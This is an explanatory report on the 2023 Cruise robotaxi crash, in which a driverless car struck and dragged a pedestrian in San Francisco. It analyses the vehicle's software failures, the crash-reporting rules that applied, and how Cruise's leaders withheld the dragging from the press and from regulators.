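# The Cruise robotaxi incident and the effect of competition on autonomous vehicle safety

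## Robotaxis, their regulators and the rules on reporting crashes

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. This account comes from the *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety. She survived with severe injuries, contrary to accounts that report her death. The Los Angeles Times (2024) noted that she had left the hospital, and Fortune (2024) described the crash as non-fatal, though the most serious in Cruise's history.

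Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of it at the time of the crash, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise opened a driverless ride service in the city in September 2021 and began charging in June 2022. Its main rival, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016. Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public around Phoenix since 2020, and by October 2023 it could also charge for them in San Francisco.

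### How a robotaxi drives

An autonomous vehicle (AV) has a computer that does all the driving while the system is on, within limits its maker sets. A robotaxi is an AV that carries passengers for hire. US federal documents use the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that do the driving.

Robotaxis do all of the driving, unlike the driver assistance systems now common in private cars. Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human must pay full attention throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which don't need a human ready to take over as long as they stay within their operational design domain, meaning the areas, road types, speeds, weather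 and hours for which they were designed. Level 5 has no such limits, and no existing product meets it.

Driving, by the definition in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the rulebook of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), takes in detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning maneuvers, steering and controlling speed. It leaves out choosing the destination. Software does these jobs in a chain that repeats many times a second:

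- **Sensing.** Cameras record images, and lidar units, which time the return of laser pulses, measure how far away things are.
- **Tracking.** The software sorts what the sensors pick up into classes such as car or pedestrian, gives each object an identity number and follows its position and speed from one moment to the next.
- **Prediction.** A model estimates where each tracked object will go. Cruise used deep learning for this, according to the engineering firm Exponent, whose partly redacted report Cruise published along with the law firm's.
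- **Planning.** The software picks a path and a speed that fit those predictions, slowing for one road user or steering around another.

Every stage depends on the one before it. If the tracker loses a pedestrian, the prediction model cannot predict that person's movements. Cruise's car did have a cruder fallback, since it could brake for an occupied patch of road even when it could not identify what was there. The industry usually bases its case for AVs on wide sensor coverage and quick reactions. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that these offer only the possibility of safety. He argued that a car also has to classify and track correctly what its sensors register, and that this is the harder part.

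Cruise's cars had another layer of software to respond after an impact. It estimated whether contact had occurred, whether the object was a vehicle or something smaller that might be a person, which side of the car was hit and how severe any injury was likely to be. It then selected a way of stopping based on those estimates. A wrong estimate could therefore produce the wrong maneuver even if the rest of the car was working properly.

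### Taking out the safety driver

AV companies generally begin testing with a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who can take over from the automated driving system. California required this person to be either driving the car or watching its operation and able to take control immediately. Once a company removes the safety driver, the system must handle its own failures.

A robotaxi also lacks human abilities that people wouldn't list as driving skills. A person in the car can feel a bump, hear bystanders shouting, get out to look and call an ambulance. Koopman argued that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before it hit the pedestrian. His point about the dragging is hard to dispute, because Exponent's engineers, working for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without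 investigating. It is much less clear whether a human would have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

Companies replace part of the safety driver's role with remote assistance. Staff in a distant center can see a vehicle's video and advise or stop it, but they do not watch every vehicle all the time. For driverless testing, the California DMV required a two-way communication link between the car and a remote operator with a suitable license and training. The company had to monitor the link and the vehicle's status continuously, which is much less than having someone watch the road. Under the DMV's definition, a remote operator might also be able to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop, but neither ability was required.

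Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away by Koopman's estimate. They could see and hear what was happening around a car and talk to people at the scene, and on October 2 emergency crews asked them through this link to keep the car where it was. They had connected within about five seconds of the impact, but that was too late to act because the car was already moving again. Remote assistance suits slow problems, such as a car stuck behind a delivery truck. It helps with fast ones only if the car stays put until someone has looked, as Koopman recommends after any collision.

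The car's own actions in the meantime depend on its minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an AV seeks when it cannot or should not continue. Despite the name, California's rules define this as a "low-risk operating condition," and Koopman points out that the SAE standard behind the term does not require the risk to be minimal in any objective sense. Under Cruise's scheme for system faults, a car whose ability to drive was in doubt would pull over to the side of the road. One that had partly lost its main driving system would slow gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and one that had lost the main system entirely would stop quickly in its lane.

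Neither stopping in the lane nor pulling over is always safe. A car that stops in its lane may block a bus or a fire engine, while pulling over requires the car to move when something has gone wrong and its software may have misjudged what. California's deployment rules favored pulling over. They required applicants to describe how their vehicles would stop after a dangerous failure, including by moving a safe distance from the travel lanes "to the extent practicable." San Francisco's complaints gave companies another reason to pull over. Between late May and the end of December 2022, 911 callers reported 92 separate unplanned stops by AVs, most of them Cruise's. These pressures may explain why Cruise's engineers would program what the company called a pullover maneuver. After a collision with a person, though, it seems the system should at least meet Koopman's condition and establish where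 every pedestrian is, including under the car, before it moves.

### Who decided what in October 2023

Three regulators and the city each had some authority over robotaxis on San Francisco's streets, but none had authority over the whole operation.

The DMV decided whether a vehicle could be on the road. It issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which covered commercial service to the public. A company that was only testing could not charge passengers. To deploy, it had to describe the operational design domain, summarize its test miles and collisions, and certify that the technology was designed to obey traffic law and that the company was satisfied the vehicles were safe. The DMV had to approve the application if it was complete and the testing also satisfied the department. There was no driving exam with a pass mark, so the DMV relied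 largely on evidence from the applicant. Each car also needed a recorder that kept sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the rule set no minimum for the time after it, which looks odd in hindsight.

The DMV had a stronger power to withdraw permission. It could suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company had misrepresented safety information, or if the department concluded from the vehicles' performance that they were not safe for the public.

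The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for pay, decided whether robotaxis could charge fares. An applicant for driverless service needed a DMV deployment permit and a plan for protecting its passengers. In August 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The CPUC did not limit the size of the fleet, reasoning that the DMV had authority over whether the vehicles could technically drive safely. A DMV suspension automatically halted a company's paid driverless service. The CPUC later reminded Cruise in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) that companies had to send it every report the DMV required, at the same time as they sent it to the DMV.

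San Francisco could object to driverless cars but could not veto them. Before testing, a company had to notify local authorities in writing of the streets, hours and number of vehicles, and the city could enforce traffic law and its own ordinances. When Cruise applied to expand, the city's transportation agencies and the mayor's disability office objected. They asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps. The CPUC ruled that this was not a proper protest, because it raised policy objections and reopened questions that an earlier decision had settled. Los Angeles asked for cities to have their own permitting power, but the CPUC refused to delegate any.

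Cruise replied to the objectors that the DMV was responsible for the car's technical performance and the city for traffic violations. Both points had a basis in law. They also meant that San Francisco's main complaint, that the cars stopped unpredictably in traffic, did not count as a reason to refuse the expansion in the proceeding where the city could be heard. The CPUC called the stops concerning and pointed to an ongoing rulemaking on what data companies should report, but it approved the expansion without waiting for the outcome.

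NHTSA does not license vehicles before use. Under a 1966 federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, unless they obtain an exemption. Those standards cover how a vehicle is built and equipped, not how well a person or automated system drives it. Once vehicles are in use, the agency can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall, a formal correction that for an AV is often a software update. The law classes an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment, so NHTSA can treat faulty driving software much as it would a faulty brake. The agency can act before anyone is injured, but it needs information about what is happening on the road to do so.

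### What companies had to report

To meet that need, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order in June 2021 that requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 assistance. The version in effect in October 2023 was NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which applied from May 15, 2023, until NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced it in June 2025. The second amended order listed more than a hundred companies, including Cruise, General Motors and Waymo.

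The order covered a crash on a public road if the system had been on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. If the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user," the company had to report it within one calendar day of learning about it and file an updated report on the tenth day. Reports on crashes that led only to a tow-away or an airbag deployment were due within five days, and lesser crashes of automated vehicles went into a monthly report. If a company later received material new or materially different information, it had to file another update by the fifteenth of the following month.

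NHTSA drafted the order to keep companies from delaying reports by claiming ignorance. The one-day deadline ran from when a company received notice in any form, including a news story, whether or not it had verified the information. A company that did not yet have all the facts had to report those it had, explain what was missing and provide the rest later. Each update had to be complete without referring to an earlier report. For failing to report "timely, fully, or truthfully," a company faced penalties of up to $26,315 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $131.6 million for a related series of violations.

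Most of the form consisted of set fields, but companies also had to write a narrative describing the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details," an instruction NHTSA later quoted in its settlement with Cruise. For the October 2 crash, the dragging belonged in the post-crash details. A company could ask NHTSA to keep the narrative from the public as confidential business information, but it still had to give the agency the full account.

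The California DMV's testing rules set a longer deadline, giving a company ten days to report a collision with a full description of how it had happened. The separate rules for deployed vehicles covered the reporting of safety defects but not collisions. So in the first days after a serious crash, the only written account a company automatically owed any of these regulators was the one to NHTSA. Anything the company told the DMV, the CPUC or the city before the ten days were up would come through phone calls, meetings and video, and no form prescribed what those had to contain.

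## How the Cruise vehicle struck and dragged the pedestrian

The crash took place at 9:29 p.m. at Fifth and Market Streets in downtown San Francisco. The partly redacted Exponent report is the fullest record of it. Exponent's engineers examined the car's video and sensor logs frame by frame, but they relied on data that Cruise supplied. Koopman collected the timings scattered through the report into one sequence. He accepted nearly all of Exponent's facts but disagreed with much of its interpretation.

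The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car first touched the pedestrian. The car, which had no passengers, was in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan Sentra beside it in the left. The pedestrian was crossing Fifth Street from right to left as the two cars approached.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car's lidar detects the pedestrian and the software starts tracking her | slowing for a red light |
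| −9.2 | Both cars are pulling away on a green light | just above zero |
| −7.9 | She steps into the far crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses its steady track of her | about 17.6 mph |
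| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet short of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| +1.78 | It stops | zero |
| +1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath | rising to at most 7.7 mph |
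| +5.8 | The software registers a fault and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good | zero |

### Before the Nissan hit her

The Cruise software had been tracking the pedestrian for half a minute before she stepped in front of the car. It had classified her correctly while she crossed Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and waited at the corner. She then started across Fifth Street, again against the signal, about two seconds after the light turned green for the two cars.

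The software predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the car's lane by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. It went from 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing in front of it, and she did clear the lane. Koopman objects that accelerating toward a pedestrian is risky even when the prediction is confident, because it leaves less time to react if anything changes. He also argues that it was inconsistent with California's vehicle code, which he reads as requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. But the wording he quotes requires a driver to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. San Francisco's police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian, and found the driver most at fault. Koopman's legal argument is therefore debatable, but his objection about reaction time doesn't depend on it.

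A clearer warning came 4.8 seconds before the impact, when the paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. A moment later she stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. In the video she seems to be waving at that traffic and does not appear to look left toward the Nissan. The Cruise software checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's path and found no conflict, so the car drove on. According to Exponent, the software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her. The car shifted slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because of her, but didn't slow down.

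Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car worked as designed, but the design did not cover the situation, which safety engineers call a functional insufficiency. The car could predict where each road user was going, but apparently could not represent what would happen if two of them collided.

### The last three seconds

The Nissan threw the pedestrian onto its hood and then its roof. Its driver swerved left across the center line and back to the right, carrying her for about 1.7 seconds before she fell off toward the Cruise car's lane. By then, the Cruise car was about one car length behind. It had held its speed for the first second after the Nissan hit her, then begun to accelerate gently. Its software was no longer tracking her steadily and recognized her only intermittently. She landed face down on the left side of the Cruise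 car's lane.

The Cruise car eventually braked because of a cruder fallback check in its software, which responds to an occupied patch of road even when the software can't identify what is there. The check predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The software issued the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car slowed by only half a mile per hour.

A short calculation shows how little time there was. The distance a car needs to stop is

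distance = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration. When the pedestrian landed, the car was doing 18.4 mph, or 27.0 feet per second, and had 21.5 feet to go. Suppose it could brake at 0.8 g, or eight-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. That is an assumption about hard braking on a dry road, not a figure from Exponent. Braking alone then takes up about 14.1 feet. The other 7.4 feet allow about 0.27 seconds for every kind of delay, in the software and in the brakes. The car took about 0.53 seconds just to issue the command, and by then it had roughly 7 feet left and needed 15.

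The result doesn't depend much on the assumed braking rate. At 0.7 g, roughly what Exponent's stopping times for human drivers imply, the allowable delay falls to 0.2 seconds, and at 1 g it rises to 0.38 seconds. To stop in time after a 0.53-second delay, the car would have had to brake at about 1.6 g, well above the 1.17 g peak its instruments recorded.

Using their own method, Exponent's engineers similarly calculated that a brake request no later than 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, even allowing for the lag in the brakes. She landed at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, concedes that a real system may need some time to respond, but argues that even a slightly quicker response would probably have reduced her injuries. Exponent agreed that earlier braking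 might have reduced them but did not calculate by how much. At the same assumed 0.8 g, brakes that took hold 0.4 seconds after she landed would have cut the speed at impact to about 9 mph, roughly half of what it was. Koopman acknowledges that faster reactions have a drawback, because a car that brakes at every doubtful detection will often brake unnecessarily.

Exponent's summary is harder to reconcile with these numbers. It states that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. At that moment the Cruise car was traveling at 17.6 mph, roughly 75 feet from where it later hit her. With the same half-second delay and assumed braking, it would have stopped in under 30 feet. The blacked-out pages may explain the summary's wording, but nothing in the published pages supports it.

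### Why the car moved again

Cruise's collision software used the object track from just before contact to determine which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was so low and close to the car that the lidar units supplying the track could detect only one of her legs, which was bent up and out toward the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and the software classified the impact as a side collision.

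Because the software classified the collision as a side impact, it chose a pullover maneuver, which Exponent calls an "outermost lane stop." If it had classified the collision as a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place.

Exponent ruled out a failure to recognize a human being as the reason the car moved after the collision. After any collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so the patchy classification in the preceding seconds did not affect its response. The error was in the person's location. This makes the design harder to defend, because Cruise's rules allowed a car to drive on after hitting a presumed pedestrian if the impact was on the side. Koopman considers that a poor approach to safety in itself, whatever the sensors got wrong.

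A mapping error also contributed. When the car first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane behind flexible posts to its right, so it met the location requirement for the pullover it was about to attempt. But its software's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed put even though it had misjudged the impact. In its blog post on the findings, Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor but not a leading cause. Koopman argues that maps will always contain some errors and that a car has to be safe in spite of them.

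The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. It had requested remote assistance but did not wait for an answer.

### How the dragging ended

The car dragged the pedestrian for about 20 feet over seven seconds, at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to its left side camera the whole time. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. Koopman points out that the car could have detected her without a sensor underneath if the software had recognized what this camera recorded. He suspects that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car.

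Two seconds into the pullover, the pedestrian's body was holding the car back enough to trigger its traction control, which limits wheelspin. The left rear wheel then turned by a different amount from the other three, and the difference grew. Cruise's software monitored for this kind of discrepancy as a sign of malfunction, and 5.8 seconds after the impact it put the car into a degraded state, which ended the pullover. Exponent describes what followed as an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman notes that this fits better with the gradual stop in Cruise's published scheme for faults. The car stopped with its left rear tire on her legs.

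The dragging ended because the software diagnosed a fault in the car. It never detected that someone was trapped. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over, and without the wheel slip this one might have gone that far. Koopman counts the fault monitor among the things that went right. It did limit the harm, but a person whose body resisted the wheels less might not have triggered it.

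### Whose fault, and by what standard

Cruise argued that a hit-and-run driver had caused the crash and that nobody could have foreseen what followed. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver." Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an "edge case," and staff used the phrases "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" in internal discussions. When Cruise released Exponent's findings in January 2024, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian, which is stronger than Exponent's own wording. Cruise's summary also left out Exponent's finding that the car's failure to anticipate her entering its lane was a contributing factor. Press coverage sometimes went further. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that, according to Exponent, the robotaxi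 could not have predicted the accident.

For the first impact, Exponent compared the Cruise car with a reasonable human driver. Research on reaction times suggests that people need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and Exponent allowed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking. The Nissan hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent concluded that a human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit her too, and added that glare or the car's roof pillar might have hidden the Nissan's impact from the driver.

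This argument is reasonable but less conclusive than it looks. A braking car covers less ground each second, so we cannot just add the reaction and braking times and compare the total with 2.9 seconds. By the stopping formula, again assuming 0.8 g, a driver who began braking 2 seconds after the Nissan's impact would have stopped about ten feet short of the pedestrian. A driver who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking. Exponent accepted that some reasonable drivers would have noticed the first collision and braked or swerved. Many human drivers would therefore have hit her, but some of the quicker ones would have avoided her.

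Koopman instead judges Cruise by what a careful designer should have provided for. Most serious harm on the roads comes from uncommon events, and analysts count deaths per hundred million miles, so the rarity of a crash does not show that the risk was acceptable. He considers it quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw her into another lane. Cruise did not need to predict her exact path, because a car can slow down when its software detects that a pedestrian and a nearby vehicle are about to collide, and wait until the situation is clearer. Koopman adds in his other paper that the same caution was needed for a simpler reason, since the pedestrian might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's lane.

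People inside Cruise may also have worried about a related weakness. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup ...* (Mathews, 2024) quotes a former employee who said that the cars could not detect objects too close to the ground. Staff joked that one might run over the mayor's cat. This is one anonymous recollection, and Exponent's finding was narrower, concerning only what the lidar could detect right next to the car. Still, the recollection suggests that trouble with something low in the road was foreseeable.

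Koopman's sharpest criticism is that Exponent kept changing the standard. When the car accelerated toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk, the engineers in effect treated it as a highly capable machine that could rely on its own predictions. When it failed to recognize an imminent collision a few feet away, they treated its limits as understandable. When it braked late, they compared it with a human driver, who could not have reacted in time, although they had calculated that a machine could have. The industry argues for AVs partly on the grounds that they react quickly, so it seems fair to ask how fast this one reacted.

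The human comparison helps to show whether the pedestrian would have been better off with a person driving the second car, which is uncertain for the first impact. Koopman's standard shows whether Cruise could have built a safer car, and it clearly could have. The choice of standard makes no difference for the dragging, because the Nissan's driver had nothing to do with the second movement and Exponent itself believed that an attentive human would have remained stopped after the impact. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on assigning blame for harm done by AI systems, also focuses on the dragging. It treats Cruise as the relevant defendant in a product liability claim because Cruise designed the software that controlled the car after the collision.

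### What the redactions leave unknown

Cruise withheld details that would settle several of these disputes. Exponent's engineers recorded the pedestrian moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, but the published version of their report omits her direction. Koopman thinks she may have been heading back toward the curb she came from, which would have taken her across the Cruise car's lane. If so, the car had even more reason to slow down, and the claim that only the Nissan could have put her in its path is weaker.

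The half-second delay before braking is also unexplained. Exponent's chapter on the Nissan's impact has a section on how the AV interpreted that impact. In the chapter on the AV's own impact, Cruise blacked out the section in the corresponding place, including its heading. The published report therefore shows when the software issued the braking command but not what it was computing during the delay. Cruise also removed the tables and text on how the car chose its response to a collision. Exponent reviewed Cruise's internal justification for where a car could pull over, but the published pages omit it. The only stated purpose of the maneuver is to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

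Exponent's remit did not include reviewing Cruise's overall safety systems or culture, so it is not publicly known whether Cruise had identified this hazard beforehand and accepted it, or had never considered it. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. The Exponent report also contains at least one inconsistency. In the summary, the Nissan's brake lights come on a tenth of a second after it hits the pedestrian, but in the detailed reconstruction they come on more than a second and a half later, a tenth of a second after she falls off the car.

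### What the recall changed

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled its collision detection software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated November 2, listed all 950 recalled units of the driverless system as defective. The company said the car tended to pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still, such as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official form dated November 7, gave the same description.

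Cruise wrote that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. The company had already installed it on the test cars that still had safety drivers, and promised to install it on its driverless cars before they returned to the road. Neither filing describes how the new software worked. Cruise may have improved the car's estimate of where an impact had occurred, or it may have stopped the car from moving after any collision with a person. The first change would have left in place the rule that Koopman objected to, under which a car could move after hitting someone without a human checking first.

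Cruise also estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise (2023) repeated the figure in a public statement and said it was striving to make such events rarer. The estimate came from historical driving data and simulations that the company did not publish. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. If such collisions happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one by then was about 40 percent at the high end of Cruise's estimated rate and about 5 percent at the low end. One crash can't establish the true rate, but it makes the low end look optimistic.

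*Operational Agency* treats the recall as confirmation that the car's safety design was defective. Cruise said it had filed "in an abundance of caution," although the form lists every unit as defective. The filings covered only what the car did after a collision. They did not mention the acceleration toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk, the failure to recognize the coming collision in the next lane, the loss of tracking or the late braking. Cruise later wrote that it had updated its software to address "the underlying issues," but did not list them.

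NHTSA had opened a broader investigation on October 16, 2023, into whether Cruise's cars were exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians. It was prompted by two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. According to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of them were collisions, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall dealt with the cars' behavior after a collision and Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads. It made no finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough before they hit anyone.

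## What Cruise knew and what it told regulators and the press

Cruise's remote assistance contractors were probably the first people working for the company to learn that the car had moved again. They connected while it was still dragging the pedestrian. One later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps," and another that the car was already pulling over. Cruise did not interview them until October 10, a week after it had briefed its regulators without mentioning the dragging.

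Most of the public record of those days is in the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise commissioned and released in January 2024. The report gives conflicting times for a few events, and the table includes both.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Oct 2, 9:29 p.m. | The car hits and drags the pedestrian |
| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise grades the crash as a minor collision |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise raises it to the most serious grade |
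| Oct 3, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press statement |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer reports the second movement to colleagues |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | The crisis team, then senior leaders, discuss the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. | Cruise briefs the mayor's office |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV and the California Highway Patrol |
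| About 12:30 p.m. | Cruise telephones the CPUC |
| 12:40 p.m. | Senior leaders see the engineers' analysis and keep the fleet running |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its one-day report with NHTSA |
| 3:30 p.m. | Cruise briefs the city's transportation, police and fire departments |
| Oct 6 | Forbes reports the dragging |
| Oct 10 or 11 | Cruise files its ten-day report with NHTSA |
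| Oct 13 | Cruise sends the DMV the full video |
| Oct 19 | Cruise sends the CPUC the full video |
| Oct 24 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |

### How the news spread inside the company

Cruise apparently graded the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it that way. Koopman considers this unexplained, since both the remote staff and the contractors who went to the scene knew that a pedestrian was seriously injured. He also found that a bystander called the emergency services, with no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

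One contractor at the scene saw blood and pieces of skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting his photos to the usual Slack channel. He believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The photos reached an internal database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but its records do not show who looked at which files.

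Cruise's executives were more worried about the news coverage. Early stories and a fire department statement had left out the Nissan, which made it look as if only Cruise's car had hit the pedestrian. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting her first. The company was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, and senior staff wrote to each other that they were "under siege" and "drowning." More than 200 people passed through an online "war room" that Cruise had set up to work out what had happened and how to respond, but according to Quinn Emanuel it dealt almost exclusively with the press. Cruise also had a written procedure for serious incidents, but one employee said staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive."

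The full video, 45 seconds long and taken from nine cameras, showed the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed all the other data from the car, more than four hours later. Without the video, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, inferred from remote assistance data that the car had gone forward another one or two car lengths. He posted this in a channel with 77 employees. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, he replied, "I believe so."

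By the end of the two early-morning meetings, more than 100 people had attended a discussion of the dragging. During the first meeting, chief operating officer Gil West messaged chief executive Vogt and five other leaders that the car had moved after the collision. Vogt responded by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. Three weeks later, Cruise published the results of such a simulation in a blog post as evidence that one of its cars would have avoided the pedestrian.

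Around midday, engineers showed the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. The fleet kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three more weeks with collision software that Cruise later recalled as defective. That evening, less than 24 hours after the crash, the leaders closed the war room. Some employees proposed a smaller group to follow up on what Cruise still had to tell people, and the chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, supported the idea, but nobody set one up.

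### What journalists heard

Cruise's press statement left out the dragging because its writers did not yet know about it. The communications team was also unaware of the dragging when it wrote, for reporters to use without attribution, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian."

By the end of the 6:45 a.m. meeting, the senior leaders did know. Vogt, the communications chief Aaron McLear and others discussed correcting the statement and decided against it. One participant said they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Another employee described the mood as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner." Well into the afternoon, staff kept giving reporters the false claim about a complete stop and showing them a slowed-down video that ended at about the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. CNBC, ABC News and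 Engadget all published versions of the false account.

Two days later, a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging from Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked Cruise about it. Cruise chose not to answer because it wanted to avoid another round of coverage. It did not drop the false line until October 13, when a company lawyer saw it and wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

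McLear's justification was that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press." Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objected that Cruise had already shared an account, and concluded that it had misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. The evidence is hard to read any other way, since the leaders knew the account was wrong, considered correcting it and let their staff go on repeating it.

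### Letting the video speak for itself

During the night, Cruise's executives also discussed what to show officials. Vogt cut a four-second clip in which only the Nissan hits the pedestrian, and David Estrada, the head of government affairs, wanted to show it to regulators before any longer video. His deputy, Prashanthi Raman, asked Wood for a version that stopped when the pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car, and Wood made it at 3:21 a.m. Koopman's *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024), written the day the Quinn Emanuel report came out, calls this a pivotal moment. But Wood did not report the car's second movement until 24 minutes later, which counts against the most damaging interpretation, that the clip was cut to hide that movement. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise showed either short clip to any official.

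Once the full video was available, the teams preparing the briefings decided to show it. Someone would give an overview, Wood would play the video from his home computer, and Cruise would answer questions. Employees repeatedly told Quinn Emanuel that the video "speaks for itself." Cruise had handled earlier incidents the same way, but this time the plan depended on officials seeing the last few seconds of an upsetting video and knowing what to ask.

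Raman and Wood met the mayor's transportation adviser, probably at 10:05 a.m., because an hour earlier Wood was preparing for the NHTSA briefing. They played the video twice over a poor connection. Raman recalled that the adviser noticed the car moving again but did not ask about the dragging, and neither Raman nor Wood brought it up. Raman said she first learned of the second movement when she saw it in that meeting, but attendance records list her at the 6:00 a.m. meeting, where the crisis team discussed it.

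Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and something the company would need to explain, according to notes taken at the time. The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved.

NHTSA had, in effect, already asked Cruise what the car did after the impact. In an email that morning, the agency requested information on how the car had moved before and "following impact," and on whether the car or remote assistance could tell that a pedestrian was trapped.

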